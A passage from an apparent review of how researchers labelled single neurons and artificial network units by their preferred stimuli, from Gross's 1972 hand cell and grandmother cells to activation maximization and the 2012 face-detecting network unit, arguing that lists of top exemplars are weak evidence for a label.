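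In *Visual Properties of Neurons in Inferotemporal Cortex of the Macaque*, Gross, Rocha-Miranda and Bender (1972) tried again with a wider range of stimuli. They studied 263 cells in 17 anaesthetized macaques, projecting slits of light onto a screen and moving cardboard shapes across the back of it by hand. The cells had very large receptive fields, which always included or bordered the centre of gaze.

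One cell did not respond to any of the light stimuli but fired vigorously when the experimenters waved a hand at the screen. They spent the next 12 hours testing it with paper cutouts to find its trigger feature, then ranked all the cutouts by the strength of the response. The ranking matched the cutouts' "similarity (for us)" to the shadow of a monkey's hand, but did not match any simple physical dimension that they could find.

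Gross and colleagues gave an early ranked list of stimuli as evidence of what a cell responds to. They used the whole order, asking whether the response rose with resemblance to a hand across all the shapes. A list of top exemplars would show only that the shapes with the strongest responses resemble a hand. The figure in their paper shows nine shapes from left to right, starting with two that had no effect, continuing with some that had a little, and ending with the one that drove the cell most. A reader can see which shapes had no effect and judge how much a shape has to change before the response weakens.

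The full ranking also let the researchers reject other explanations for the cell's responses. For example, the cell did not simply prefer larger shapes, because ranking the shapes by area gave a different order from ranking them by response. A few strong stimuli could not have shown this, since they might all have been large as well as handlike.

The weakness in "for us" is that the people who judged how handlike each shape was had also watched the cell respond to it, and they reported no numerical measure of the match. A combination of simpler properties, such as several narrow bars side by side, might fit the order equally well. Gross and colleagues described the cell cautiously in 1972. They captioned the figure as showing a cell that apparently had "very complex trigger features", and elsewhere they wrote of three cells that preferred "handlike" dark stimuli. In his later essay, Gross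 calls the cell in the figure a "hand" cell.

Even if "hand" is the right word, it is too broad. The cell responded well to fingers pointing up or sideways, as a monkey usually sees its own, but very little to fingers pointing down. It therefore fails the coverage claim for hands in general. It might respond to something like "my own hand", but that is also a guess about what the response is for.

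### Best of what was at hand

Gross and colleagues called their set of frequently used stimuli "impoverished" compared with both the shapes they could have used and the things that matter to a monkey. They had chosen the stimuli partly for convenience. They could make dark stimuli by cutting paper or picking up whatever was nearby, and they abandoned checkerboards, which worked well on several cells, because the edges of a receptive field were hard to locate with them. Of the 128 cells that responded to dark stimuli, about 50 responded best to a rectangle. For the rest, the best stimulus the experimenters could find was a particular complex shape, but with such a small set, "preferred stimulus" can only mean the best of those tried.

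Even a very effective stimulus did not always suggest what feature a cell responded to. At least three cells responded better to complex coloured pictures, such as photographs of faces or trees, than to the standard stimuli, but Gross and colleagues never determined which part of the pictures mattered. The group later found that oval toilet brushes were often good stimuli, and Gross writes that he still does not know why. Several cells fired much more to a solid object held at the screen than to any flat image of it, so testing them with even a perfect photograph would have underestimated their response to the object.

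The rankings also depended on the animal's state. When the monkey's brain waves became slow and regular, almost all the cells responded weakly or not at all to stimuli that had worked before. Gross and colleagues learned to watch the brain waves and rouse the animal with sounds, touches or smells before continuing. Most cells also responded less when the same stimulus came back within five seconds, and some needed more than 15 seconds to recover. Over 12 hours of testing, an effective shape could easily have dropped several places because of when it was shown. A network with fixed weights avoids this problem because the same input gives the same activation every time.

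In the main area that the group studied, about 20% of the responsive cells fired below their resting rate for certain stimuli, and no stimulus raised them above it. The fifth dogma fits these cells only if a change from the resting rate in either direction signals certainty. If an experimenter ranked stimuli by firing rate alone, the top ones would be those that don't affect the cell.

The uneven search also made it hard to compare areas. More cells in the main area than in the neighbouring one responded to unusual shapes. But the neighbouring cells responded more readily to ordinary slits, so Gross and colleagues had less reason to try anything else on them, and they acknowledged that this alone might explain the difference.

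The group added the hand cell to the draft of its first paper on these receptive fields, in 1969, only after the neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber urged them to include it. Gross recalls that for 12 years nobody published an attempt to replicate the findings. He suspects that one reason was that the group made little use of quantitative methods and mechanical stimulus presentation. Laboratories that later surveyed the same cortex found cells selective for hands and faces.

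### Gnostic units and grandmother cells

The experimenters had some reason to expect a cell to respond to a hand. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, credits this idea to the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski, whose book *Integrative Activity of the Brain* (1967) predicted single cells for faces, hands, facial expressions, places and other things that people recognize at a glance. Konorski called them gnostic units, from the Greek word for knowledge, and thought they formed separate areas of the cortex called gnostic fields.

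He had not recorded from any such cell. He extended Hubel and Wiesel's finding that cells further along the visual pathway respond to more specific patterns, and combined it with evidence from brain damage. Some people with temporal lobe damage can no longer recognize faces, although they see well otherwise, and monkeys without the inferotemporal cortex have comparable trouble with objects. The destruction of a field of cells for one kind of thing could explain such a specific loss, but so could, equally well, the destruction of a region that represented faces through patterns of activity across many cells. The argument therefore supports the fields better than the units.

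Jerome Lettvin presented a similar idea as a joke in a lecture at MIT in about 1969. In his story, a neurosurgeon named Akakhi Akakhievitch finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, whether she appears in person, upside down, in caricature or stuffed. He removes these cells from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Afterwards, Portnoy remembers the blintzes he ate but not who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

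The cells in the story satisfy two claims that a label can make, exclusivity and coverage. A list of strong stimuli could not establish either one.

The term "grandmother cell" spread within a few years, but writers used it to mean different things. Gross treats gnostic units and grandmother cells as virtually identical. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, argues that they are different ideas and that conflating them hid other explanations of why cells respond selectively. She also notes that writers often left open whether a grandmother cell responds to one's own grandmother or to grandmothers in general. In Lettvin's story, the cells respond to one particular mother, since Portnoy can still think about mothers in the abstract.

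According to *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, Barlow thought in 1972 that one cell could not represent all the dimensions of something a person sees, and proposed that a small number of "cardinal cells" do it together. He chose the name because there are more cardinals than popes, a play on the psychologist William James's "pontifical cell", a single cell to which all of consciousness would be attached. Each cardinal cell still has a meaning of its own, because it has its own trigger feature and fires fast to signal certainty that the feature is present.

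Other people often cited Gross's hand cell as evidence for grandmother cells, but Gross himself became more doubtful. In 2002 he still allowed that cells in monkeys trained on arbitrary objects seemed to qualify. In the later autobiographical essay he writes that the evidence on inferotemporal cells, including those in trained monkeys, gives "an overwhelming 'no'" to both gnostic units and grandmother cells. A face cell there responds to many faces in varying degrees, and different cells respond to the same set of faces in different patterns. Identifying the face the monkey is looking at therefore requires the pattern across the group, including the moderate responses.

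## Objections and alternatives before deep learning, 1984 to 2006

Gross's group checked how common cells like the hand cell are long before he rejected grandmother cells outright. In *Stimulus-Selective Properties of Inferior Temporal Neurons in the Macaque*, Desimone, Albright and colleagues (1984) recorded from 151 cells in the inferotemporal cortex of three monkeys. They tested the cells with simple stimuli, such as bars of different sizes, orientations and colours, and with 14 objects: models of a head, a hand, an apple, a banana, a flower, a snake and a spider, a furry monkey doll, and six brushes of different colours. When a cell preferred some of these stimuli, they tried to find out which feature mattered.

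| Result | Cells |
|---|---|
| No response, or one too weak to study | 41 |
| Similar response to everything | 44 |
| Selective for shape, colour, texture or a combination | 33 |
| Selective, but the critical feature remained unknown | 28 |
| Selective for hands or faces | 5 |

Any set of responses can be ranked, so each of the 44 unselective cells also had a best stimulus, but it revealed little about the cell because other stimuli evoked similar responses. Even of the 66 selective cells, 61% responded at least weakly to every stimulus. Desimone and colleagues concluded that most cells in this region are not detectors for particular objects, and that the region probably represents an object by a pattern of activity across many cells. They thought faces, and more rarely hands, might be exceptions.

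The 28 cells in the fourth row pose a different problem for anyone reading a list of strong stimuli. Such a cell might respond well to a brush and a hand, which share no obvious feature that the ineffective objects lack. None of the simple shapes, colours or textures the experimenters tried had any effect. They had the impression that the cells were selective for some feature but could not name it.

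The experimenters looked for a critical feature by testing altered versions of a cell's preferred object. One cell responded to the model hand and to no other object. It also responded strongly to a plain white cutout of a hand, so most of the effect came from the outline. A photograph of the hand, cut into ten pieces and rearranged, produced only a small response. Filling the gaps between the fingers of a cutout abolished the response, and a comb-like shape with similarly spaced prongs was also ineffective.

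The cell might still be responding to a particular arrangement of curved prongs and not to hands as such. Desimone and colleagues considered this objection and replied that the list of the cell's requirements was by then close to a description of a hand. That is a fair defence of the label. It depends on the altered hands that failed to excite the cell strongly, which a list of the cell's strongest stimuli would omit.

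### Simplifying an effective object

Keiji Tanaka and his colleagues in Japan made this kind of dissection routine. Tanaka's *Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision* (1996) traces their reduction method to the 1984 study and describes it in four steps.

1. Show the cell many three-dimensional models of animals and plants, from different sides, and note which ones work.
2. Film the effective models, show the images on a monitor, and pick the one with the strongest response.
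3. Simplify that image step by step while recording from the cell.
4. Stop at the simplest version that still produces the maximal response, and call it the critical feature.

For one cell, the most effective object was a water bottle. The experimenters reduced it to a vertical ellipse with a bar projecting downwards, so "bottle" would have been a poor label. Tanaka's group determined the critical features of hundreds of cells and found that most cells in the area required something more complex than a line or a colour but simpler than a whole object.

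The group then altered the critical feature to test which changes affected the cell's response. One cell that responded best to a model pear required a rounded body and a rounded head pointing up and to the left, joined by a smooth, concave neck. It did not respond to the body or the head alone. Replacing the round head with a square one eliminated the response, and cutting the body in half reduced it by 51%. Giving the neck sharp corners reduced it by 78%, and giving it straight sides reduced it by 85%. Changing the length or width of the projection made little difference. A list of exemplars would have included the pear and perhaps other objects with a similar outline, but the reader would have had to guess which parts of the outline mattered.

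The reduction method is fast because it tries removing each part of an image only once, leaving the part out if the response holds, instead of testing every combination of parts. For an image with ten removable parts, at 50 seconds per test including repetitions, this takes about eight minutes, compared with about 14 hours to test all 1,024 combinations.

The shortcut can mislead if either of two parts is enough to drive the cell. The experimenter removes one part, sees no change in the cell's response, and discards it. The other part then seems essential, although the first would have driven the cell just as well. Because the search starts from a single object, it may also never reach an unrelated kind of stimulus that drives the same cell.

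Recordings from neighbouring cells suggest that critical features are not just artefacts of the search used to find them. When Tanaka's group found one cell's critical feature and tested the cells directly above and below it with the same stimuli, those cells commonly responded to the feature or to related shapes, while cells more than a few hundred micrometres to the side did not.

### Averaging over every spike

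Spike-triggered averaging does not require a preferred stimulus to start from. The experimenter shows a rapid series of varied images, notes which image preceded each spike, and averages those images. If s_t is the image in frame t, written as a list of brightness values above or below the mean, and n_t is the number of spikes that follow it after a short delay, then

STA = (n_1 s_1 + n_2 s_2 + … + n_T s_T) / (n_1 + n_2 + … + n_T).

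Each frame counts once for every spike, so moderate responses contribute as well as strong ones. In the following invented example, each image has three patches, each light (+1) or dark (−1), and the experimenter shows every combination once.

| Patch A | Patch B | Patch C | Spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| light | dark | light | 7 |
| light | dark | dark | 6 |
| light | light | dark | 4 |
| light | light | light | 3 |
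| dark | dark | light | 3 |
| dark | dark | dark | 3 |
| dark | light | light | 0 |
| dark | light | dark | 0 |

For patch A, 20 spikes followed a light patch and 6 a dark one, so its average is (20 − 6)/26, or 0.54. The average is −0.46 for B and exactly 0 for C. The cell therefore responds to light on A and darkness on B, and C is irrelevant. C is light in the image that produced the most spikes, and that image alone doesn't show that C could as well have been dark. The top two images together would show this, but they leave out the other six, which produced half of the 26 spikes and show that light on A or darkness on B has some effect by itself.

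With only three patches, every combination can appear equally often. But in photographs, neighbouring patches tend to have similar brightness, so an irrelevant patch next to an important one would also stand out in the average. Felsen, Touryan and colleagues corrected for this in *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* (2005), where they applied the method to simple cells in the cat's visual cortex.

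The average fails for many complex cells because they respond to a pattern and to its negative. If a cell fires six times whenever patches A and B differ, and never when they match, each patch is light before half of the spikes and dark before the other half, so all three averages are zero. But the product of A and B is −1 before every spike, compared with an average of 0 over all eight images. Spike-triggered covariance looks for such relationships between patches, and Felsen and colleagues used it for their complex cells. In 17 of the 26 cells they analysed this way, they found two patterns that influenced the response.

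They also plotted each cell's average response against the amount of its preferred pattern in the image, from strongly negative through zero to strongly positive. Like a tuning curve, the plot includes the moderate responses that a list of exemplars leaves out. In complex cells, the response rose at both ends.

Felsen and colleagues built random images that matched the photographs, frame by frame, in contrast and in the amount of a cell's preferred pattern. Simple cells were equally sensitive to the pattern in both sets, but complex cells were markedly more sensitive to it in the photographs. The choice of images therefore matters, because the rest of the image affects how strongly a complex cell responds to its pattern, as the background did for Levick's retinal cell. Felsen and colleagues cautioned that by "preferred feature" they did not mean the stimulus that drives a cell best.

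### The Jennifer Aniston cell

The most famous cell of this period, the "Jennifer Aniston neuron", is named after its preferred stimulus. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight people with severe epilepsy. Doctors had implanted electrodes in the patients' medial temporal lobes, a region involved in memory, to find where their seizures began.

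The experiment had two stages. In the morning, a patient looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview with the patient. The researchers quickly worked out which pictures had produced a response. Later they showed three to eight different views of each person or thing in those pictures, mixed with other pictures. As in the frog experiments, the search for an effective stimulus came before the test of invariance.

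In one patient, a brain cell fired for all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It barely responded to the other 80 pictures, including some of her with the actor Brad Pitt. In another patient, a cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name, which shares no simple visual feature with her face. Years later, researchers found units that responded to a similar range of inputs in networks trained on both images and text.

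Quian Quiroga and colleagues used the ranking of all 87 pictures to measure how well "Jennifer Aniston" fitted the first cell. They calculated the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen picture of her alone produces a stronger response than a randomly chosen other picture. The area was 1.00, so all seven pictures of her alone outranked all 80 others. None of 99 randomly chosen sets of seven pictures had an area as large. They also published a chart of the response to every picture. The ranking and chart are much better evidence than a list of seven strong stimuli, because they also show that every picture of her alone produced a strong response and that no other picture produced one nearly as strong.

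The electrodes often picked up several cells at once. Of 993 recorded signals, the researchers attributed 343 to single cells and the rest to small groups. They found a significant response to at least one picture in 132 signals, and in 51 of those the response held across different views of the same person or thing.

One of these signals shows how much a label can depend on who interprets the pictures. It responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both as the Sydney Opera House, and the signal also responded to the words "Sydney Opera" but not to "Eiffel Tower". Someone working only from the list of pictures might have labeled it "buildings with unusual roofs".

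### How many other things would drive the cell

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that the cell responded only to Jennifer Aniston. They pointed out that some signals responded to more than one person or object, and that they had tried only a tiny fraction of possible stimuli. They also thought they would have been unlikely to find an effective picture so quickly if each cell responded to just one thing.

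The next day's recording supported their caution. *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, a Scientific American article by three of the researchers, reports that the cell also fired at pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. A cell that responded to Luke Skywalker also responded to Yoda. The article notes that someone could defend the idea of a grandmother cell by widening the concept, for example to "the two blond women from *Friends*". But if researchers widen the label to fit every unexpected stimulus, no result could show that the label is wrong.

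Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), turned the argument from quick discovery into a calculation. Let a be the fraction of all the things a person knows that would drive a given cell. If a cell responds to r out of S pictures, and every value of a was equally likely beforehand, then the probability density of a after the experiment is proportional to

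a^r (1 − a)^(S − r).

Let a be the fraction of all pictures that a cell responds to. If the cell responds to 1 picture out of 100, the most likely value of a is 1%, but its probability-weighted average is about 2%. If the cell responds to none, the average is still about 1%. Because a hundred pictures give little information about a single cell, Waydo and colleagues combined 1,425 recorded signals from 34 sessions, which averaged 42 signals and 88 pictures each.

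Their best estimate of a was 0.54%. If an adult recognizes between 10,000 and 30,000 different things, a typical cell would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them. By a rough calculation, if every cell responded to just one of 10,000 things and the pictures were a random sample, an average session with 42 cells and 88 pictures would produce 0.37 responsive cells, or about one every three sessions. The experiments averaged 7.9 per session.

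The estimate is less firm than the range of 50 to 150 suggests, for several reasons:

- It depends on what counts as a response. Waydo and colleagues required a firing rate five standard deviations above the resting level. With three standard deviations, the estimate rises to 1.2%, or 120 to 360 things.
- The pictures were not a random sample, because the researchers chose things the patients knew well. These tend to drive more cells, so Waydo and colleagues regard the figure as an upper bound. The Scientific American article says that the number of cells per concept could be 10 or 100 times smaller than they calculated. Since the same fraction determines both numbers, the number of things per cell would shrink equally.
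- The model treats all cells as equally selective. It predicts 15.9 responsive signals per session, about twice the number observed, although Waydo and colleagues considered the overall fit good. The cells that did respond may therefore respond to more things than the average suggests, while many others respond to very few or have a different function.

*Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons* (2015) reports a much larger number, with 432 cells in two parts of the same region encoding an average of 26% of the objects shown. Different definitions of a response may explain part of the difference, since a lower threshold more than doubled the 2006 estimate. But both studies make it unlikely that a typical cell there responds to only one thing.

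### Bar detectors in a network trained on curvature

Researchers could choose the task an artificial network learned, which they could not do when recording from a brain. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a small network to infer a surface's curvature from its shading. The receptive fields of its hidden units, the ones between input and output, looked surprisingly like those of visual cortex cells that neuroscientists commonly regard as edge or bar detectors.

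Anyone who had recorded from these units without knowing the task would probably have called them bar detectors as well. The label might accurately describe what activates them, but it would be misleading about their function, because the network's task was to compute curvature. The result shows that the same receptive field is compatible with more than one function, but it does not show that the cells in the cortex compute curvature.

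Lehky and Sejnowski therefore argued that a unit's function also depends on its connections to later stages, which they called its projective field. In a simple network with one hidden layer, leaving out constant terms, the activation of hidden unit u and its contribution to output j are

a_u(x) = f(w_u · x) and c_uj(x) = v_uj a_u(x),

where x is the input, w_u contains the weights into the unit, v_uj is the weight from the unit to the output, and f is a fixed function. The ranking of inputs by a_u(x) does not involve v_uj at all. Two units with identical incoming weights have identical exemplars, even if one of them raises the network's estimate of curvature and the other lowers it.

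This objection also applies to a tuning curve, a spike-triggered average or a complete table of activations, since they all describe only what drives the unit.

### Plotting every activation

*Density Plots of Hidden Value Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands* (Berkeley, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) showed what a complete record of activations can add. The network in the study classified short logical arguments, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B", by type and validity. It had 14 inputs, ten hidden units and three outputs.

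After training, they ran all 576 training arguments through the network and recorded every hidden unit's activation for each one, a step that Berkeley compares to recording from single cells in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*. They then plotted each unit's activations, with one dot per argument. A dot's horizontal position is the activation, and its vertical position is random to keep the dots from overlapping.

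In many units the dots formed separate bands. The researchers then looked for what they called definite features, meaning an input value that is the same for every argument in a band, or two input values that are always equal or always opposite within it. One unit had three bands of equal size:

| Mean activation | Arguments | What all of them have in common |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 192 | "Not both … and …" |
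| 0.11 | 192 | "If … then …" |
| 0.03 | 192 | "… or …" |

The top nine arguments for this unit would all come from the highest band, so a reader who saw only those would label the unit a "not both" detector. That label is true but incomplete, because the unit's activation separates all three connectives. Without the plot, a reader might dismiss both 0.11 and 0.03 as noise, because the difference between them looks negligible beside 0.82.

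The plot cannot show whether the network uses such a small difference. For each of the ten hidden units, however, all valid arguments of the form "If A then B; A; therefore B" fell in a single band. Taken together, the properties of those bands came close to the textbook rule for this kind of argument. They left out one condition, that the second letter and the conclusion must be either both negated or both not negated, which the restricted training set had made unnecessary.

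Other units were harder to summarize. One had 456 arguments with nothing in common in a band near zero, 12 in a band around 0.81, and 86 in a band around 0.99. Arguments in the top band shared two matches between letters, and those in the middle band shared the same two matches plus several other properties, including the connective "or". A list of exemplars would probably have led to a reasonable label for this unit, but the small middle band would have gone unnoticed.

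Berkeley took the bands as evidence that such networks may be symbolic systems, which *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks* calls premature. The researchers designed the method for value units, whose activation peaks at one total input and falls off on either side. These units often produce clear bands, but other kinds may show a continuous spread with no obvious place to divide it. Such a spread is still useful evidence, because it is a reason to doubt a yes-or-no label.

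### Why researchers kept starting with the strongest response

The people who raised these objections also relied on strong responses. Desimone and colleagues classified 24 cells as selective for shape, and 14 of those did not respond to any bar or slit. If the experimenters had shown only bars and slits, they would have recorded those 14 cells as unresponsive and had no responses to analyze. Tanaka's method begins with the most effective object, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues chose their second set of pictures based on which pictures in the first set had evoked responses. *Explicit Object Representation by Sparse Neural Codes* (Waydo, 2008) states that the purpose of the first session was to find at least one stimulus for which some cell was selective.

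Later experimenters, like Hubel and Wiesel, had too little time to test every stimulus. Even a 12-by-12-pixel image, the size Felsen and colleagues used, has more than 10^43 versions if each pixel is either black or white. Kreiman, in *From the Highest Echelons of Visual Processing to Cognition*, writes that experimenters therefore often choose stimuli that have worked before. Spike-triggered averaging avoids this search only if the cell fires often enough to the images in the series. A cell that needs a complete face would rarely fire to random pixel patterns, so there would be few spikes to average.

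Experimenters had also had little success building up stimuli from simple shapes. Gross's group tested cells with outlines made by adding regular bumps to a circle, which can be combined to make any outline. Some cells preferred bumps of a certain frequency. But Tanaka reports that a cell's response to a combined outline was far from the sum of its responses to the components, so experimenters could not predict the effect of a complex shape from tests with simple ones, and it was better to start with an object that already drew a response.

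This is a good argument for starting with the strongest response, but not for stopping there. The experimenters who relied on it went on to remove parts of the stimulus, change the view, or measure the response to everything else they had shown. The argument applies only partly to artificial networks, because anyone who ranks the inputs already has an activation for each one.

Untested stimuli are much less of a concern for small networks. In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018) cite the Aniston cell as an example of the problem and avoid it by testing their networks on every pattern in an artificial data set. They counted a unit as selective only if its activations for one category did not overlap with its activations for any other category. Usually no more than 10% of the hidden units met this criterion.

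## Ranking test images for deep network units, 2008 to 2012

A researcher can test a network on every possible input if the inputs are short codes, but not if they are photographs. This became a practical problem after 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues found an efficient way to train networks with many layers. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) noted that researchers commonly published pictures of what the first layer had learned, and that more work was needed on the layers above it.

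### Why only the first layer has pictures

Before any nonlinear step, a first-layer unit computes

a(x) = w · x + b,

where x lists the brightness of each pixel, w holds one weight per pixel, and b is a constant. Since w has as many numbers as the image has pixels, anyone can print it as an image, called a filter. In networks trained on handwritten digits the filters often look like pen strokes, and in networks trained on photographs they often look like edges.

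The filter is also the unit's preferred stimulus. Let ‖x‖ be the norm of an image, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Among all images with norm ρ, the one with the highest activation is

x* = ρ w / ‖w‖,

which is the filter at a different contrast. Apart from b and the length of w, x* also determines the unit's response to every other image. For a first-layer unit, then, knowing the preferred stimulus is almost the same as knowing everything.

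This doesn't work for second-layer units, which have a weight for each first-layer unit instead of each pixel. The first-layer units also apply a nonlinear function to their sums before passing them on. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng (2007), in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2*, drew each second-layer unit as a weighted sum of first-layer filters. Erhan and colleagues objected that nobody knew how many filters to include, and that the sum ignores the nonlinear step.

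A made-up case with two pixels, A and B, shows how misleading a weighted sum of filters can be. One first-layer unit outputs A − B if that is positive and zero otherwise, and another does the same for B − A. A second-layer unit adds the first output to 0.9 times the second, so it responds to a difference in brightness in either direction. The weighted sum of the two filters is (1, −1) + 0.9 × (−1, 1) = (0.1, −0.1). Displayed as an image, this is an almost uniform grey, so the unit appears to do almost nothing.

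Lee and colleagues also tested their second-layer units, using stimuli and a procedure from published recordings of cells in V2, the area after the striate cortex. For pairs of lines meeting at an angle, they charted a unit's response to a grid of combinations. The best angle lay between 60° and 120° for 17% of their units, compared with 22% of the recorded cells. For a second set, which included bars, angles, arcs and three-armed stars, they printed the three stimuli that drove each of several units most, a short list of exemplars copied fairly directly from physiology. As in the physiology, the test could only find a preference among line drawings, because the units were shown nothing else.

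### Computing the strongest input

Erhan and colleagues wanted a method for any layer of almost any network. They reasoned that the pattern that activates a unit most "could be a good first-order representation" of the unit's behaviour. They wrote that a researcher could find such a pattern simply by taking the training or test images that produce the highest activation. They did not stop there because it was unclear how many images to keep or how to combine them. A reader would also have to work out what the images have in common, and perhaps only part of each image matters, which is hard to tell by looking.

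They also saw no need to restrict the search to existing images. If θ stands for the network's weights and constants, which stay fixed, and h_ij for the activation of unit i in layer j, the problem becomes

x* = arg max h_ij(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

This method is called activation maximization. It limits the norm of the image because doubling the contrast of an image that activates a first-layer unit also doubles w · x, so without a limit there would be no strongest image.

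1. Start from an image of random pixels.
2. Calculate the gradient, which gives the effect on the activation of a small change in each pixel.
3. Change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Rescale the image to the average norm of the images in the data set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the activation hardly rises any more.

Such a search climbs to the nearest peak, which may not be the highest, so Erhan and colleagues started it from nine random images for each unit and kept the best result. They tried it on two kinds of network with three hidden layers, trained without labels on 2.5 million 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. To their surprise, most starting points led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. Some third-layer patterns looked like distorted digits.

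They then fed each unit's pattern to the other units. Most patterns activated their own unit far more than the others. This is a useful check on the pattern, but it doesn't show whether the unit also responds to quite different inputs.

Because searches from different starting points agreed, Erhan and colleagues thought each unit's response might have only one peak, in which case a single picture would be a reasonable summary. The two-pixel unit above, at a norm of 1, has two peaks, an activation of 1.41 when A is brighter and 1.27 when B is brighter. Keeping the best result discards the second pattern, and averaging the two gives a blank image. Erhan and colleagues mentioned both options, along with displaying every peak. On 12-by-12-pixel patches of photographs, the search still tended to find one pattern, but on 20-by-20 patches it no longer did, and they suspected that the method had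 worked only because the earlier images were so simple.

A different problem appeared in larger networks. Nguyen and colleagues recount that unconstrained searches often produced noise that activated a unit strongly but didn't look like anything. Researchers responded by penalizing rough or extreme pixels, and later by searching only among images that a second network could generate. The resulting pictures were recognizable, partly because these constraints excluded images that weren't.

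Erhan and colleagues say very little about neuroscience. They liken some units to complex cells, hope to compare higher layers with the visual cortex, and conclude that their approach has limitations, "like the analysis of individual neurons in the brain by neuroscientists". They support looking for the maximum only with their own tentative statement that it "could be" useful, and cite no recordings from cells.

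Their paper also gives a good description of how computed images differ from real ones, by comparing activation maximization with a technique in which they fixed a unit in the "on" state and let the network generate matching images. Activation maximization produces a feature, and the reader has to decide which examples fit it, whereas with generated samples the reader has to work out the shared feature from the examples. Readers of a ranked list of photographs also have to work out the shared feature.

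### How far a unit tolerates change

Stanford University's *Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks*, a web page for a 2010 paper by Quoc Le and colleagues, points out that even the exact image that activates a unit most shows little about how the unit responds to other images. It addresses this with a method adapted from Pietro Berkes and Laurenz Wiskott, which measures how sharply the activation curves downwards in each direction around that image. The unit tolerates changes in directions where the curvature is small. One unit, whose best image was a striped edge pattern, tolerated shifts, rotations and changes of scale. Its activation fell fastest when the edges of the pattern tilted in opposite directions.

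According to the same page, the best image alone can mislead, because units with random weights, which have learned nothing, can also have neat stripes as their best image. Only the directions of tolerance, which were often messy in the random units, distinguished them from trained units.

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, had already turned tolerance into a score. They began by giving each unit its own threshold, set so that the unit "fires" at about 1% of random inputs. Next they found inputs that activate the unit almost maximally, altered them, and counted how often it still fired. With G as the share of random inputs that make unit u fire, and L as the share of altered inputs that do, the score is

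S(u) = L(u) / G(u).

A unit's score is the rate at which it fires at altered inputs divided by G, the rate at which it fires at inputs in general. Dividing by G stops a unit from earning a high score simply by firing at everything. With G at exactly 1%, a unit that fires at every altered input scores 100. Some tests used striped patterns that were shifted or rotated. Others used video at 60 frames a second, and the altered inputs were the same patch of the picture up to five frames earlier or later. In a convolutional network, the average score for objects turning in depth rose from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second. In a plainer type of network, depth helped only a little.

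The procedure is close to the second step of Lettvin and colleagues' method, in which they varied everything except the suspected feature. Lettvin's group used the variations to discover what the feature was. Goodfellow and colleagues never had to name a feature, because a unit can score well without anyone knowing what it detects. They also tried scoring units by how much they reveal about an object's category, but none of their networks gave good results.

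They say more about neuroscience than Erhan and colleagues do. They cite the Halle Berry cell as a model of invariance, but warn that it might respond to other things if tested on more images. Their basic assumption, that a unit should respond strongly when its feature is present and weakly when it is absent, resembles Barlow's, though they do not cite him. They make an exception for the many units that could signal a feature as easily with a low value as with a high one, and score each of these in whichever direction gives the better result.

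### The face unit

Two years after that failure with object categories, some of the same researchers had units that separated faces and cats from other things. Drawing on neuroscience, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* whether a network could learn something like a "grandmother neuron" from unlabelled images. They cited the 1984 study by Desimone's group and the 2005 study of the Jennifer Aniston cell as evidence that highly selective cells might exist.

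"Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning" (2012) describes a nine-layer network with a billion connections, trained on 10 million unlabeled frames from YouTube videos. Each frame came from a different video and measured 200 by 200 pixels. The network learned to reconstruct its input from a limited set of active units. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

But they needed labels to find a face unit afterwards. They assembled 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 were faces and the rest were random pictures from ImageNet. For each unit, they placed 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activations and measured how accurately each threshold separated faces from the other images. They chose the unit with the best accuracy as the face detector.

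| Classifier | Accuracy on faces |
|---|---|
| Answering "no face" every time | 64.8% |
| Best unit in the same network before training | 67.0% |
| Best first-layer unit | 71.0% |
| Best unit after training without face images | 72.5% |
| Best of 100,000 simple filters | 74.0% |
| Best unit in the trained network | 81.7% |

Picking the best of many units on the same images that supply the score inflates the best unit's score. The untrained network is a good control for this, since its best unit had the same advantage and barely beat guessing. The best unit in the network trained without faces did slightly worse than a simple filter, so the face unit's selectivity does seem to come from faces in the videos.

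Still, 81.7% accuracy is modest for something called a detector. It means about 6,800 errors, roughly half as many as answering "no face" every time would produce. Accuracy alone also does not distinguish missed faces from false alarms. The unit could have found only 48% of the faces with no false alarms, or every face with a third of the images it picked out not being faces, or anything in between.

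### Forty-eight pictures

Le and colleagues displayed exemplars only after choosing the unit. They printed the 48 test images with the highest activations, about 0.13% of the set, beside an image computed by activation maximization with the norm fixed at 1. They took both as confirmation that the unit had learned the concept of a face.

The 48 top-ranked images are weak evidence that the unit detects faces. Le and colleagues had chosen the unit because its activation separates faces from other pictures, and more than a third of the test images were faces, so faces were to be expected near the top. The list could have revealed a kind of object that activates the unit more strongly than any face does, but as support for the face label it mostly repeats what the unit's accuracy had already established. The paper's histograms are more useful because they show the activations for all the faces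 and all the other images, including where the two overlap.

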